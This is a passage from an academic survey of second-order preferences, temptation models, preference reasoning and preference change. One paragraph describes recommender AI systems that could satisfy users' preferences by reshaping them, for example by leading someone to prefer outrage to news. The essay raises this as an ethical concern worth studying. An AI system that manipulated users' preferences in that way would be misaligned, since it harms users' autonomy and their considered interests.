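Someone who always gives in behaves exactly like Strotz's dieter, and Gul and Pesendorfer show that her preferences are a limiting case of their model, in which resisting becomes prohibitively difficult. But the two theories differ on whether removing the burger benefits her. In Strotz's theory, she has one set of preferences in the morning and another at lunch, so removing the burger satisfies the first but frustrates the second. In Gul and Pesendorfer's, her preferences do not change, and she is unambiguously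 better off without the burger. Her behaviour cannot show which theory is right, because both predict the same behaviour. Treating the morning ranking as authoritative is an assumption, as it was when Frankfurt treated second-order volitions that way.

### What the theorem identifies

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person ranks menus by their formula if and only if her ranking meets four conditions. Three extend the usual axioms of expected utility from lotteries to menus of lotteries. For menus, the independence axiom also requires that she not care whether a coin toss that partly determines her lunch happens before or after she orders.

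The new condition, set betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. In the example, the menu of both meals is worth 4, between 5 and 3. The condition follows from two ideas about temptation: an option she does not choose can never help her, and only the most tempting of those unchosen options can hurt her.

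If the conditions hold, we can work out both utilities from her ranking of menus. We get u from menus with a single option, and v from how much worse a menu becomes when we add a temptation. Adding the burger to the salad lowers the menu's value from 5 to 4, so the burger is more tempting than the salad by 1.

This method fails if she gives in, because the drop is then 2 however tempting the burger is. We can still measure the temptation by using a meal she would resist the burger for. Suppose a risotto has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the burger's v is 4. Adding the burger to a menu with only the risotto lowers the menu's value from 10 to 10 − 4 = 6, and this drop of 4 is how much more tempting the burger is than the risotto.

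For anyone who sometimes resists temptation, the two utilities, u and v, share a unit, unless one is constant or merely rescales the other. We can multiply both by the same positive number and add any constant to either, but we can't rescale one alone. We can therefore meaningfully say that the burger's pull is half as strong as the salad's advantage in commitment utility (1 against 2). For someone who never resists, u and v have separate units, so the comparison is meaningless.

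Inferring this much from a ranking depends on set betweenness. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that this condition excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose a man finds cake irresistible on half of all days and crisps irresistible on the other half, and never knows in advance which it will be. Eating salad is worth 5 to him, and giving in is worth 3. A menu of salad and cake is worth 4 on average, and so is a menu of salad and crisps. A menu with all three is worth only 3, because he gives in every day. The combined menu is therefore worse than either of the smaller ones, which set betweenness forbids. They propose replacing set betweenness with a condition called desire for commitment, under which a tempted person would always rather commit to some option on the menu than keep the whole menu. The man meets this condition, since salad alone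 is worth 5 to him.

Uncertainty about what is best causes a different problem, because it gives people a reason to want more options. Stovall (2013), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, models someone who expects to be tempted and is also unsure what will be best for her. Suppose our dieter takes up running. On half of all days her values are unchanged, so the menu of both meals is worth 4 and salad alone is worth 5. On the other half she has trained hard and ought to eat more, so the burger has a u of 5 and the salad a u of 4, with v as before. She orders the burger on those days, and the menu of both is worth (5 + 1) − 1 = 5, while salad alone is worth 4. Averaged over the two kinds of day, the menu of both and salad alone are each worth 4.5, and burger alone is worth 4. She therefore ranks the menus as an untempted person does, although she has to resist the burger half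 the time.

Stovall's model accounts for such people by adding a stage. The agent first chooses a set of menus and later chooses a menu from that set. If the runner could wait until she knew how hard she had trained, she would pick the salad restaurant on easy days, and that choice would reveal that the burger tempts her.

Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, question independence instead. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a third option that the dieter does not choose can never change her choice between the other two, because she always compares the same sums. Noor and Takeoka let each further bit of resistance cost more than the last. Suppose the cost is the square of the difference in v. Between the salad and the burger, the dieter gets 5 − 1 = 4 from the salad and 3 from the burger, so she orders the salad. If the waiter then mentions an ice cream sundae with a u of 0 and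 a v of 2, she gets 5 − 4 = 1 from the salad, 3 − 1 = 2 from the burger, and 0 from the sundae, so she orders the burger as a compromise. This seems realistic, and their models still satisfy set betweenness.

All of these models assume that the dieter is free of temptation when she chooses the restaurant. If she smells the burger restaurant from the street, she may choose it because she is already tempted, and her choice of menu then reveals her considered view no better than her choice of lunch does. Noor (2022) therefore drops the assumption that a preference for commitment reveals temptation. He supposes instead that distance from the consequences of a choice separates what a person thinks best from what tempts her. On this approach, we learn more about the dieter's considered view by asking what she would choose for a lunch several weeks away.

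### Two orders of preference, or two rankings of food

In one respect, ranking menus seems to give us what Frankfurt wanted, because it distinguishes a dieter who resists temptation from one who has never been tempted. Both eat salad, but only the first would pay to keep the burger off the menu. However, u and v both rank meals, not preferences. Formally, they resemble Watson's two systems, one for what a person values and one for what moves her, except that their sum determines what she chooses.

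The ranking of menus is not a ranking of preferences either. The formula gives only what menus are worth to the dieter with her current tastes, not whether she wants to change those tastes. If a pill reduced the burger's v to 0, the menu of both meals would be worth 5 to her instead of 4. She could still refuse the pill if she felt about her appetite for burgers as Watson's celibate felt about sex, even though she would rather eat where burgers are not on offer. Another dieter with the same ranking of menus could take it gladly. To tell them apart, we would have to add the pill to the things they rank, as we did for Frankfurt's addicts.

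A person may prefer a smaller menu even when her desires don't conflict. A guest whose host has cooked a burger and a salad may want the salad but dislike turning down the burger in front of the host. She ranks a menu with only salad above one with both, and one with both above one with only the burger. Someone tempted by the burger can have the same ranking, but this guest feels no craving.

Nehring (2006), in *Self-Control through Second-Order Preferences*, links self-control directly to preferences about preferences, a language that Gul and Pesendorfer do not use. We can apply it to the dieter by supposing that she chooses at lunch which ranking to act on. If she acts on her commitment ranking, she eats the salad, which is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to her after subtracting the effort of resisting the burger. If she acts on her temptation ranking, she eats the burger, which is worth 3, so she prefers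 to act on her commitment ranking. When the burger's v is 4, acting on her commitment ranking is worth only 5 − 4 = 1, and she prefers to act on her temptation ranking.

This version gives each menu the same value as Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, so no choice among these menus could be evidence for one description over the other. We also have to distinguish the ranking she would choose to act on if resisting took no effort from the one she chooses given the effort it takes. In the second case, her preference about which ranking to act on supports giving in, yet she may wish that following the commitment ranking were easier, as the unwilling addict does.

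Two rankings may also be too few for her to choose between. Suppose the restaurant adds a fish burger with a u of 4.5 and a v of 0.8. Its sum is 5.3, so by Gul and Pesendorfer's formula she orders it, and the menu is worth 5.3 − 1 = 4.3. But her commitment ranking puts the salad first and her temptation ranking puts the ordinary burger first, so she wouldn't order the fish burger if she acted on either ranking alone. To describe this compromise as a choice among preferences, we have to let her act on a mixture of the two. The second-order description would predict something new only if she, like the man who wishes he wanted to visit his father, cared which ranking she acted on for a reason other than the meal and the effort.

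### Pride and guilt in choosing

Ji starts from preferences about preferences and asks how they would rank choices. He imagines two characters, Bob, who chooses an option from a menu, and Amy, who judges the preference that Bob's choice expresses. They can be two people, such as a child and a parent, or two sides of one person. Amy ranks pairs (x, A), in which Bob chooses x from menu A, and Ji reads each pair as "preferring x to everything else in A". In the basic model, Amy does not care what Bob ends up with. She values his choice at

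V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here v is the ranking that Amy thinks Bob should ideally have, so its role is almost the opposite of v's role in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. The other term, r(A), is a reference option that she compares his choice to.

Take a drinker who gives coffee an ideal value of 3 and beer an ideal value of 1. How she feels about choosing either of them depends on the reference:

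| Reference | Choosing coffee | Choosing beer |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, the best option | 0 | −2 |
| An even chance of coffee or beer | 1 | −1 |
| Beer, the worst option | 2 | 0 |

Ji interprets negative values as guilt or disappointment and positive values as pride. If coffee is the reference, the drinker scores 0 for choosing it and feels guilty about choosing beer. If beer is the reference, she is proud of choosing coffee and scores 0 for choosing beer. When the menu has only one drink, that drink is the reference, so her choice scores 0. The drinker in the first row can therefore only lose by having a choice, and the drinker in the last row can only gain. Ji calls these attitudes pure paternalism and pure libertarianism.

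Most people fall into neither category, because they feel proud of some good choices but not others, and nobody is proud of choosing clean water over polluted water. In the version of the model that Ji favours, the reference therefore depends on what Amy expects Bob to want. If u is the preference she expects him to have, the value of the reference is max [v(x) + u(x)] − max u(y), which is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula used for a new purpose. Suppose the drinker expects to want beer, with a u of 2 for beer and 0 for coffee. The reference is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so choosing coffee gives her a pride of 2. If she instead expects to prefer coffee, with a u of 1 for coffee and 0 for beer, the reference is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and choosing coffee gives her no pride.

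An odd consequence is that removing the best outcome can make a better choice possible. Ji's example is a dictator game, an experiment in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money he and a passive recipient each get. Suppose the dictator can choose a fair split of 5 each or a selfish split of 6 for himself and 4 for the recipient. His ideal ranking goes by the recipient's money, and his expected ranking goes by his own. The reference is the amount the recipient would get if the dictator chose the option that pays himself the most. Here that is 4, so the fair split scores 5 − 4 = 1. Now add a third option that gives each of them 7. The reference rises to 7, and the new option scores 7 − 7 = 0. Choosing it gives him nothing to be proud of, because he was expected to choose it anyway. A dictator who valued pride enough would rather not have the third option, although it is better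 for both players.

Ji suggests watching for dictators who remove the best option in this way, but recognises that choosing a menu is itself an act that can bring guilt. A dictator who removes the best option has chosen to leave both players poorer, and may feel responsible for that.

### The axiom that removes outcomes

The most important assumption in Ji's model is an axiom he calls relativity. Given any two menus, it must be possible to pick an option from each so that the two acts of choosing are equally good. A person can therefore choose well from a bad menu or badly from a good one. Ji imagines an investor looking for a partner who cares about money. One candidate chose $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another chose $20 when the alternative was $30. The second candidate ended up with more money, but only the first showed the preference the investor wants.

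Ji makes the axiom workable by letting Bob randomise, so every menu includes lotteries over its options. In the middle row of the table, a coin toss between coffee and beer scores 0, although neither drink does on its own.

Ji defends relativity by arguing that if it failed, there would be two menus such that any choice from the first was better than any choice from the second. Amy would then be judging the menus rather than Bob's preferences, so Ji concludes that she must care about outcomes. This doesn't seem to follow. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may feel guilty whichever she chooses, and just as guilty if she tosses a coin. She might feel no guilt if there were only one patient she could save. Under relativity, at least one way of choosing between the two patients must feel no worse than having no choice. Her guilt violates the axiom, but it is guilt about choosing and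 not only sorrow about the outcome.

Two other assumptions limit which second-order preferences the model can represent. Amy cares about Bob's preference only because of the option it leads him to choose, and she neither likes nor dislikes his being indifferent. In Ji's model, preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one had it. The man who visits his father every Sunday without wanting to already behaves as if he wanted to, so in the model he lacks nothing. Ji acknowledges that his subject differs from Frankfurt's, and gives the example of a killer who has decided not to kill but still wants to be rid of the desire.

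### When a temptation and a duty look the same

People care about both what they get and how they choose, so Ji's extended model adds a term for outcomes. The value of choosing x from A is now u(x) + v(x) − v(r(A)), where u now measures how much the person likes the outcome itself. Gul and Pesendorfer's model is the special case in which the reference r(A) is always the option in A with the highest v. The person then chooses the option with the highest u + v, and each menu has the value given by Gul and Pesendorfer's formula.

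This result makes it hard to identify second-order preferences from a ranking of menus. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, v represents the dieter's temptation, while in Ji's it represents the second-order part of her preferences, which normally reflects her ideals. For example, a grandson might like salad more than burgers but think that a good grandson would eat the burger his grandmother has grilled for him. If the salad has a u of 5 and a v of 0, and the burger has a u of 3 and a v of 1, he eats the salad when offered both and feels a guilt of 1. Salad alone is worth 5 to him, both are worth 4, and the burger alone is worth 3, which are the same values as for the dieter.

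The dieter and the grandson rank every menu of these meals the same way and order the same lunch, but she is resisting the burger as a temptation and he is failing in a duty to eat it. Even with the theorem that recovers u and v from a ranking of menus, we can't tell which of the two, if either, expresses what the person wants to want.

### One menu is never enough

Ji also shows that if the menu never changes, Amy's behaviour is indistinguishable from that of someone with only first-order preferences. When A is fixed, r(A) is fixed too, and subtracting the same number from the value of every option leaves their order unchanged. Amy therefore ranks Bob's choices from a single menu in the same order as her ideal ranking of the drinks. In each row of the table, for example, choosing coffee scores 2 more than choosing beer.

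Ji uses this result to explain why earlier writers doubted that preferences about preferences added anything. They focused on a single choice, such as whether to smoke, in which the difference could not show. Ji is right about behaviour, but a difference that doesn't show in one situation can still exist. The result also assumes that Amy cares only about which option Bob picks. Jeffrey's conflicted smoker also cares whether she smokes willingly, so her ranking differs from the contented smoker's even though both make the same choice from the same menu.

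The result also means that any test must vary the menu, and the test must keep people's interest in outcomes from obscuring their interest in preferences. Ji's most direct proposal uses the recipient in a dictator game. The recipient sees what each of several candidates chose in an earlier game with someone else, then picks one of them as his dictator. He wants only money, and the candidates' earlier choices paid him nothing, so he has to judge the candidates by the preferences those choices reveal. The candidates do not know that anyone will use their choices this way.

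Suppose the recipient knows that his dictator will choose between the fair split and the selfish one, and that the candidates have these records:

- Candidate 1 chose the fair split over the selfish one.
- Candidate 2 chose 7 each when the fair and selfish splits were also available.
- Candidate 3 had only the fair split available.
- Candidate 4 had only the selfish split available.
- Candidate 5 chose the selfish split over the fair one.

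Ji predicts that the recipient will put candidate 1 first and candidate 5 last, and will be indifferent among the other three, whose choices say nothing about whether they prefer fairness to selfishness. (With the utilities from his earlier example, candidate 5 would in fact tie with the middle three, because the selfish split is worth 4 and so is the reference. If we halve the expected pull of the dictator's own money, the reference becomes 7.5 − 3 = 4.5. Candidate 1 then scores 0.5 and candidate 5 scores −0.5, while the others still score 0.)

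The design turns a wish for money into a ranking of preferences, and it can test Ji's axioms one at a time. However, the recipient values a fair-minded dictator only for the money he expects to receive. If he ranks the candidates as Ji predicts, we learn that he has drawn sensible conclusions from their records, but not whether he wants any particular preferences for himself or would feel proud of acting on them.

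### Valuing a preference by the gap it marks

Ji traces the idea behind his formula to the philosopher Sören Halldén, who proposed a simpler rule in *The Foundations of Decision Logic* (1980). Halldén valued "preferring x to y" by how much better x is than y. He imagined a man facing brain surgery that will leave him either unable to tell water from petrol or unable to tell orange juice from grape juice. The surgeon asks which preference he would rather keep. The man likes both juices more than water, but he would obviously rather keep preferring water to petrol.

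Suppose a man gives orange juice a value of 6, grape juice 5, water 4 and petrol −100. Preferring water to petrol is then worth 4 − (−100) = 104, and preferring orange juice to grape juice is worth 1. Halldén compared such gaps using lotteries, as Ramsey had. The first gap is larger than the second if and only if the man would rather toss a coin for water or grape juice than for orange juice or petrol. Here he would, because the first toss is worth 4.5 on average and the second −47. A ranking of coin tosses therefore gives a ranking of preferences.

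Halldén's rule resembles the instrumental argument that a rational agent prefers her own preferences, but it ignores how likely the man is to face each choice. If he can't tell two drinks apart and picks at random, he loses half the gap on average, which is 52 for water and petrol and 0.5 for the juices. He would therefore lose less by keeping his taste in juice if he chose between water and petrol less than once for every 104 times he chose between the juices.

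Ji criticizes the rule for covering only menus of two options, whereas his own applies to menus of any size, and he extends it to rankings of complete orderings. He also objects that the rule values only the preferences the agent already has, as if they were ideal. For the smoker, the rule sets the value of preferring smoking equal to how much better smoking is than abstaining by her present values, and it ignores her wish to prefer abstaining. This is the most serious of Ji's criticisms, since a theory of second-order preferences ought to allow for people who disown a preference.

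His remaining criticism is that Halldén always measures a choice against the worse option, as a pure libertarian would. Someone who takes pride only in hard choices would give no credit for choosing water over petrol, but might think better of a discerning choice between juices. But the man facing surgery wants to know which preference would be worst to lose, whether or not he could be proud of it.

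## Models that derive preferences from reasons or reasoning

Bonnie and Clare both rank babysitting above going out, Bonnie because she promised and Clare because she loves the child. Hausman leaves this difference to a separate theory of how people arrive at their total rankings. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2010) offers such a theory. In its model, an agent's ordering follows from more basic facts about her. Two agents can therefore have the same ordering for different reasons, and they may revise it differently when something changes.

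### Properties and their weights

Options have properties. A dinner, for example, may be vegetarian, fat-free, both or neither. Only some properties motivate an agent at any one time, and Dietrich and List call the set of those that do her motivational state. After suffering from gallstones, someone may choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. Let M be her motivational state and M(x) the set of properties in M that option x has. Then

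x ≼ y if and only if M(y) ranks at least as high as M(x).

An agent's motivational state can change while her weighing relation stays fixed. Suppose only sweetness and healthiness can motivate someone choosing a cake, and her weighing relation ranks having both properties first, healthiness alone second, sweetness alone third and neither last. She prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy if both properties motivate her, but has the opposite preference if only sweetness does. The same weighing relation gives four possible orderings of cakes, one for each set of properties that might motivate her.

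Dietrich and List derive this structure from two conditions. An agent must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. And if a new property starts to motivate her, her preference between two options that both lack it must not change. They also assume that if two motivational states are possible for her, so is the state containing only the properties they share. Her orderings then meet both conditions if and only if a single weighing relation produces them all. Without that assumption, she could treat a property as an attraction whenever a second property also motivated her, and as a drawback whenever a third did.

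### Two commuters

Maya and Tom can each take the bus, cycle or drive to work. The bus is cheap, green and comfortable, cycling is cheap and green, and driving is only comfortable. Maya cares about cost and comfort, while Tom cares about the environment and comfort. Suppose that for both of them cheapness and greenness each have a weight of 3, comfort has a weight of 2, and sets of properties rank by their total weight. (The model requires only a ranking of sets, but weights are an easy way to produce one.)

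| Option | Maya | Tom | Maya when cost no longer matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cycling | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Driving | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At first, Maya and Tom rank the three options the same way and assign them the same utilities. Then both get a large pay rise, and Maya stops thinking about cost. She now likes driving as much as the bus and puts cycling last, while Tom's ordering stays the same. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their original ordering.

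A larger domain would help, as it did with Frankfurt's addicts. Suppose we add an electric taxi that is green and comfortable but expensive. Before the pay rise, Maya ranks it level with driving and Tom ranks it level with the bus, which shows that they have different reasons. But no number of extra options would show how much weight Maya would give to the environment if she came to care about it, because greenness doesn't yet affect any of her preferences. Someone who already cares about both sweetness and healthiness reveals her whole weighing relation by ranking the four kinds of cake, but we would still need to know what might make her stop caring about one of them.

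The same approach can produce orderings much like two of those that Sen ranked morally. Suppose the payoffs in Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma are in dollars, and Ann ranks outcomes by the total of the payments that motivate her. If only her own payment motivates her, she defects. If Ben's payment motivates her too, mutual cooperation is worth $6, mutual defection $2, and each of the other two outcomes $4, so she cooperates whatever she expects Ben to do.

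Dietrich and List argue that further hypotheses make the model testable, so that we can't explain just any choice afterwards by saying that some property had begun to matter. If at most three properties can motivate a person at once, for example, her ordering can have at most 2³ = 8 levels. To predict particular choices, we also need evidence from psychology about which situations bring which properties to mind.

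### Whether the weighing relation is a deeper preference

Dietrich and List doubt that new information can explain every change of preference, though an economist might use that explanation to argue that Maya's real preferences never changed. Learning eliminates possibilities, so it doesn't easily explain why someone's preferences would switch back and forth as she moves between settings. Nor does it explain why a man fighting alcoholism stays out of a bar, since he predicts that the appeal of the wine, rather than anything he would learn inside, would reverse his preference for not drinking.

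Dietrich and List think it is more promising to reinterpret the weighing relation as a preference ordering of options as the agent perceives them. Someone who perceives a latte and a flat white as the same drink is indifferent between them. If she comes to perceive a difference, she may rank one above the other without any change in her underlying preferences. On this reading, the pay rise changed how Maya saw her commute but not her underlying preferences. The two interpretations have the same formal structure, so Dietrich and List think we may need psychology to choose between them.

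The weighing relation can therefore be a preference ordering whose domain is sets of properties. It only has to be complete and transitive over the sets that the agent compares in any one motivational state. But the identity version of the sufficiency principle still fails, because Maya and Tom differ despite having the same weighing relation. Their beliefs may be the same too, since Maya still knows what driving costs after the pay rise. A theory of the two commuters must also include their motivational states.

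The weighing relation isn't a second-order preference either, because it ranks properties, not preferences. Maya may regret that the environment doesn't motivate her, but her weighing relation doesn't represent this regret. Dietrich and List come closer to second-order preferences when they compare the properties that motivate an agent in each situation with the properties that ought to. They use this comparison to represent standards of rationality that go beyond consistency, such as those of moral and prudential theories. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that everyone's welfare ought to matter. But the standard could also be the agent's own. A smoker may think her health ought to motivate her when a friend offers her a cigarette, even though she knows that only the pleasure will motivate her then. She doesn't need to wish for different weights, because she already gives her health great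 weight whenever she thinks about it.

### Reasoning with preferences and reasoning about them

John Broome's theory of reasoning concerns how people can put their attitudes in order by thinking. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, but has never compared coffee with water. She could reason about her preferences by noting that she has these two, recalling that rational preferences are transitive, and concluding that she ought to prefer coffee to water. That conclusion is a belief, and she could hold it without acquiring the preference.

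She could instead reason with the contents of her preferences, going from "coffee rather than tea" and "tea rather than water" to "coffee rather than water". This gives her a new preference without her having to think about her preferences at all. Broome regards this as the fundamental kind of reasoning. A child who believes that it is raining, and that the picnic is off if it is raining, can conclude that the picnic is off without having any concept of belief.

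The reluctant smoker, for example, may reason about her preferences and conclude that she ought to prefer abstaining, but this gives her a new belief alongside her old preference for smoking. Broome points out that we have no account of how such a belief could remove the preference through conscious reasoning.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, turn Broome's theory into a formal model. They represent a person's mind as a set of attitudes and a rule of reasoning as an instruction to add a particular attitude whenever certain others are present. No rule can remove an attitude or respond to the absence of one, because on Broome's view explicit reasoning starts from attitudes a person has and ends in attitudes she acquires. Whether reasoning can make someone rational then depends on what rationality requires:

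- Closedness requirements say that anyone with certain attitudes must also have a further one. Transitivity is an example. Whatever theory of rationality we adopt, some set of rules achieves all its closedness requirements without ever making consistent attitudes inconsistent.
- Consistency requirements forbid combinations of attitudes, such as preferring coffee to tea and also tea to coffee. No set of rules achieves any of these, because a person who violates one has to lose an attitude.
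- Completeness requirements demand at least one attitude from a list, such as preferring coffee to tea, preferring tea to coffee, or being indifferent. If each attitude on the list could conflict with others that a person might have, no set of rules achieves the requirement without sometimes creating an inconsistency.

For example, a rule of always preferring coffee to tea would fill a gap in an ordering that doesn't rank the two. But the rule would create a cycle for someone who already prefers tea to water and water to coffee.

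Reasoning can even make matters worse, as it can for the traveller with cyclical preferences. She prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. From the first two preferences, she can reason to a preference for Cardiff over Amsterdam, but she also keeps her preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff. If she reasons the same way from the other pairs of preferences, she ends up preferring each city to both of the others.

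A similar problem arises for Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good bales of hay because it never decides which to eat. Broome thinks the ass could have one rule that leads it to intend to go left and another that leads it to intend to go right, and choose which to apply. Dietrich and colleagues object that nothing in the reasoning stops it from applying both, and that it could not then drop either intention by reasoning.

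These results depend on Broome's restrictions. If reasoning can start from the absence of an attitude or end by removing one, as theories of belief revision allow, the difficulty disappears. Even within Broome's theory, reasoning may help indirectly, since a preference formed by conscious thought may displace an unreflective one that conflicts with it. The theorems therefore cast doubt on the idea that conscious reasoning alone can produce the complete and consistent orderings economists assume, but they don't imply that people must remain inconsistent. They also lend some support to Hausman's view that rationality doesn't require completeness. Someone whose choices between two options vary with the setting may have no preference between them, though behavioural economists often infer that she has reasoned badly.

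### Whether rationality answers to preferences alone

If people form their preferences from other attitudes, a preference might misrepresent those attitudes. An agent who acted on it would then be following her preference ordering but not the attitudes behind it. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, uses temptation to ask whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to serve her preferences or the attitudes behind them.

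Before her coffee break, a woman most wants to watch one episode of a television show. Her second choice is to watch none, and her last is to watch two, because then she would not finish her work. Once she has seen one episode, she ranks two first, one second and none last. Later she returns to her original ranking. If she expects to act on whatever she prefers at the time, she knows that starting the first episode will lead to a second, so she watches none, even though she prefers one episode to none at every point.

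It seems she would do better by her own standards if she resisted the second episode, but when the time comes, she prefers to watch it. Gauthier tried to resolve this by assessing ways of deliberating instead of individual acts. He recommended keeping a resolution if this leaves you better off than if you had never made it, and by this rule she watches one episode and stops. Thoma replies that once the woman has seen the first episode, her preferences favour a way of deliberating that lets her watch two. Gauthier also pointed out that even while she is tempted, she may want to resist similar temptations in future. But she would then most prefer to make an exception today and start resisting tomorrow.

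The philosopher Edward McClennen suggested that her earlier and later selves can cooperate, since both prefer one episode to none. Thoma thinks the comparison with cooperation fails on either view of these selves. If they are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything, and if they are the same person, she has changed her mind about the agreement. Similarly, if a farmer promises to help with a neighbour's harvest and the neighbour then decides he would rather work alone, the farmer has no reason to force help on him.

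Thoma concludes that these arguments fail if preferences are the standard of instrumental rationality, and she suggests giving up that assumption. The woman may care about her work throughout, in which case her brief preference for a second episode misrepresents what she cares about. She should then resist simply because resisting serves her concerns better. If her concerns have also shifted, the arguments fail as before. In a special case, both rankings might express her concerns equally well, and she would then have reason to stick to one so that she doesn't end up watching nothing.

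A person's calmer preferences are not always the more accurate ones. Thoma cites Andreou's example of a woman who makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her request may be a better guide to what she cares about than her resolution. This is a problem for any approach that always treats a person's advance ranking as her considered view, as many models of menu choice do.

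In Dietrich and List's model, an ordering cannot misrepresent the properties that motivate the agent, because it follows from them by definition. They could say that finishing her work no longer motivates the woman on her coffee break. To say that her preference is also mistaken, we have to suppose that she still cares about her work while it isn't motivating her. Thoma suggests that the change being temporary could be evidence that she does, but this evidence is weak, because her earlier preference would also return if her concerns had really changed for half an hour and then changed back.

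### Poor, good and great options

Andreou argues that people have attitudes to options that their preferences don't capture. Her main example is the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who gets more money each time he turns up a device that causes him pain. He always prefers the next setting to the one he is on, but he would rather have no pain and no money than a fortune and agony. If he acts on each preference as it comes up, he ends up in agony.

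Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* that Andreou thinks the self-torturer's preferences can be rational but ending up in agony is not. The preferences form a cycle, so every setting is worse than some other, and Andreou holds that we therefore cannot tell from preferences alone why the last setting is a bad place to stop. But the self-torturer also judges some settings to be good or great and others poor. Andreou proposes that a series of choices should not leave him in a worse category than he could have reached. This requirement has to apply to the whole series because no single step takes him from a clearly good setting to a clearly worse category.

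Thoma replies that preferences are enough if we may assess a whole series of choices. She borrows a rule from the theory of tournaments that forbids ending up with a covered option. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything they prefer B to.

The traveller pays three fees to exchange her tickets and ends up back with Amsterdam. She still prefers this outcome to Cardiff, but not to Bangkok or to Amsterdam without the fees. Because she prefers Amsterdam without the fees both to this outcome and to Cardiff, it covers this outcome. No option covers any of the three cities at its original price, so the rule allows her to choose any of them, even though she prefers another city to each. The self-torturer's last setting is also likely to be covered. He prefers it to the setting just before it, but he prefers a setting with mild pain and a decent sum of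 money to both.

The rule weakens Andreou's case that rational choice requires categories as well as preferences. But a ranking omits some of what the categories express, such as the difference between the traveller who loves Cardiff and the one who finds it only the least bad option. Thoma's reply concerns what agents should choose, and both travellers should choose Cardiff.

Thoma agrees with Andreou that preferences are not the ultimate standard of rational choice, but for different reasons. People usually deliberate by asking what counts for and against each option, and form a preference only near the end, so they can make mistakes along the way. Suppose the traveller came to prefer Amsterdam with the fees to Amsterdam without them, although she sees nothing good about paying. If her preferences were the standard, she ought to pay, which seems wrong. She could also misjudge which option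 is good and which is great. Thoma concludes that the ultimate standard is a person's attitudes towards particular aspects of the options, such as wanting less pain or more money.

This is close to Dietrich and List's account of preferences, except that Thoma allows for people who combine their reasons badly. If Thoma is right, the rationality version of the sufficiency principle is false, because someone could have a complete and transitive ordering, follow it in every choice, and still act irrationally by the standard of what they care about.

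### How preferences change, and who changes them

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, distinguish between changes that come from new information about something we already want and fundamental changes in what we want. For example, a child who hopes to be a firefighter may grow up to prefer accountancy without learning anything about either job that explains the change. Traditional decision theory assumes that fundamental preferences are stable, and philosophers still debate whether they ever change.

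According to Strohmaier and Messerli, some models of preference change describe where the change comes from, while others only constrain its result, for instance by requiring the new preferences to be transitive. The belief-revision approach, which gives rules for adjusting the traveller's ranking after she falls in love with Amsterdam, mainly constrains the result. Dietrich and List describe a source of change, the properties that motivate an agent.

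The logicians Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu have a different model based on properties, which Dietrich and List compare with their own. Their agent ranks properties by priority, and her preference between two options depends on the most important property on which they differ. If Maya puts cost before comfort, she ranks the bus first, cycling second and driving last, as before. If she puts comfort before cost, she ranks the bus first, driving second and cycling last. She still prefers the bus to driving because cost breaks the tie, whereas in Dietrich and List's model she becomes indifferent between them when she stops caring about cost. The two models therefore describe different changes, since a person can care less about something without ceasing to care about it.

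Preferences can also appear where there were none. Someone browsing a streaming service may start with no opinion about most of the films and then come to rank them. Strohmaier and Messerli note that models like Dietrich and List's do not cover such cases. Dietrich and List assume a complete ordering in every motivational state, although they say their approach does not rule out incomplete orderings.

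The sources of preference change matter in practice because other people can exploit them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) discusses AI systems such as those that recommend music and news. These systems infer what users like from their behaviour and choose what to show them next. That choice influences users' later behaviour and, through it, their preferences. A system designed only to satisfy people's preferences could do so by changing them.

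Franklin and colleagues argue that to judge such changes we need to know people's second-order preferences, or meta-preferences, which they call "a necessary component" of any framework for the ethics of preference change. In their view, even asking what a person would prefer if she were calm, well informed and had time to reflect relies on a meta-preference, because choosing those conditions expresses one. They note that some people may feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference, which agrees with Bruckner's verdict about Kara.

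Franklin and colleagues also want to take account of preferences about how preferences form. A woman might be glad to acquire a taste for opera by learning about it, but object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal messages. Neither an ordering of operas and films nor a ranking of the tastes she might acquire would reveal this objection, because learning and subliminal messages would leave her with the same taste.

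Their argument gives us good reason to consider what people want to want, but it doesn't establish that every ethical framework must include meta-preferences. Someone could object to subliminal influence because it bypasses a person's judgement, whether or not the person minds. Meta-preferences can also change under the same influences as other preferences. If a recommender system gradually led someone to prefer outrage to news and to be glad of that preference, the result would satisfy her present meta-preferences, and we would have to decide whether her earlier ones should count instead.

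## What choices and self-reports reveal about second-order preferences

Designers of a recommender system can respect what people want to want only if they can find out what that is. Economists have looked for evidence mainly in people's attempts to restrict their own later choices. A smoker who hands her cigarettes to a friend seems to oppose a preference she expects to have later. Economists can also ask her, though many distrust self-reports.

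### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

In 2006, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported an experiment with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, and the bank then offered a random 710 of them an account that locked their savings until a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account had no other advantage over an ordinary one, but 202 people (28%) opened it. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more impatience about the near future than about the distant future were more likely to open the account, as we would expect if they wanted protection from their own later choices.

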